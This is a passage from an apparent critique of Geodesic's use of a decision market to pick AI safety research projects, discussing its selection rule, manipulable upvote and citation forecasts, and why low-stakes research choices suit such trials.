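Geodesic confirmed that its rule would choose Project B, which will probably never produce a paper. It agreed that the other calculation made more sense, but preferred a rule that people could check quickly. It also thought such extreme cases were unlikely, because a small team can usually finish a paper in nine months. A developer that combined "will an incident happen?" with "if so, will it be severe?" in the same way could make a more serious mistake.

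Upvotes and citations are also questionable results to forecast because they measure attention, and a project can attract plenty of it without making AI safer. They are easy to influence, since a trader who needs a post to reach 50 upvotes can vote for it and ask friends to do the same. The citation forecasts are also slow to check, as they could take up to 21 months to settle.

Even so, choosing research projects is a sensible way to try out a decision market. A bad choice wastes a few months of work and harms nobody, so Geodesic could have used random selection, which is too dangerous for the riskiest model releases.
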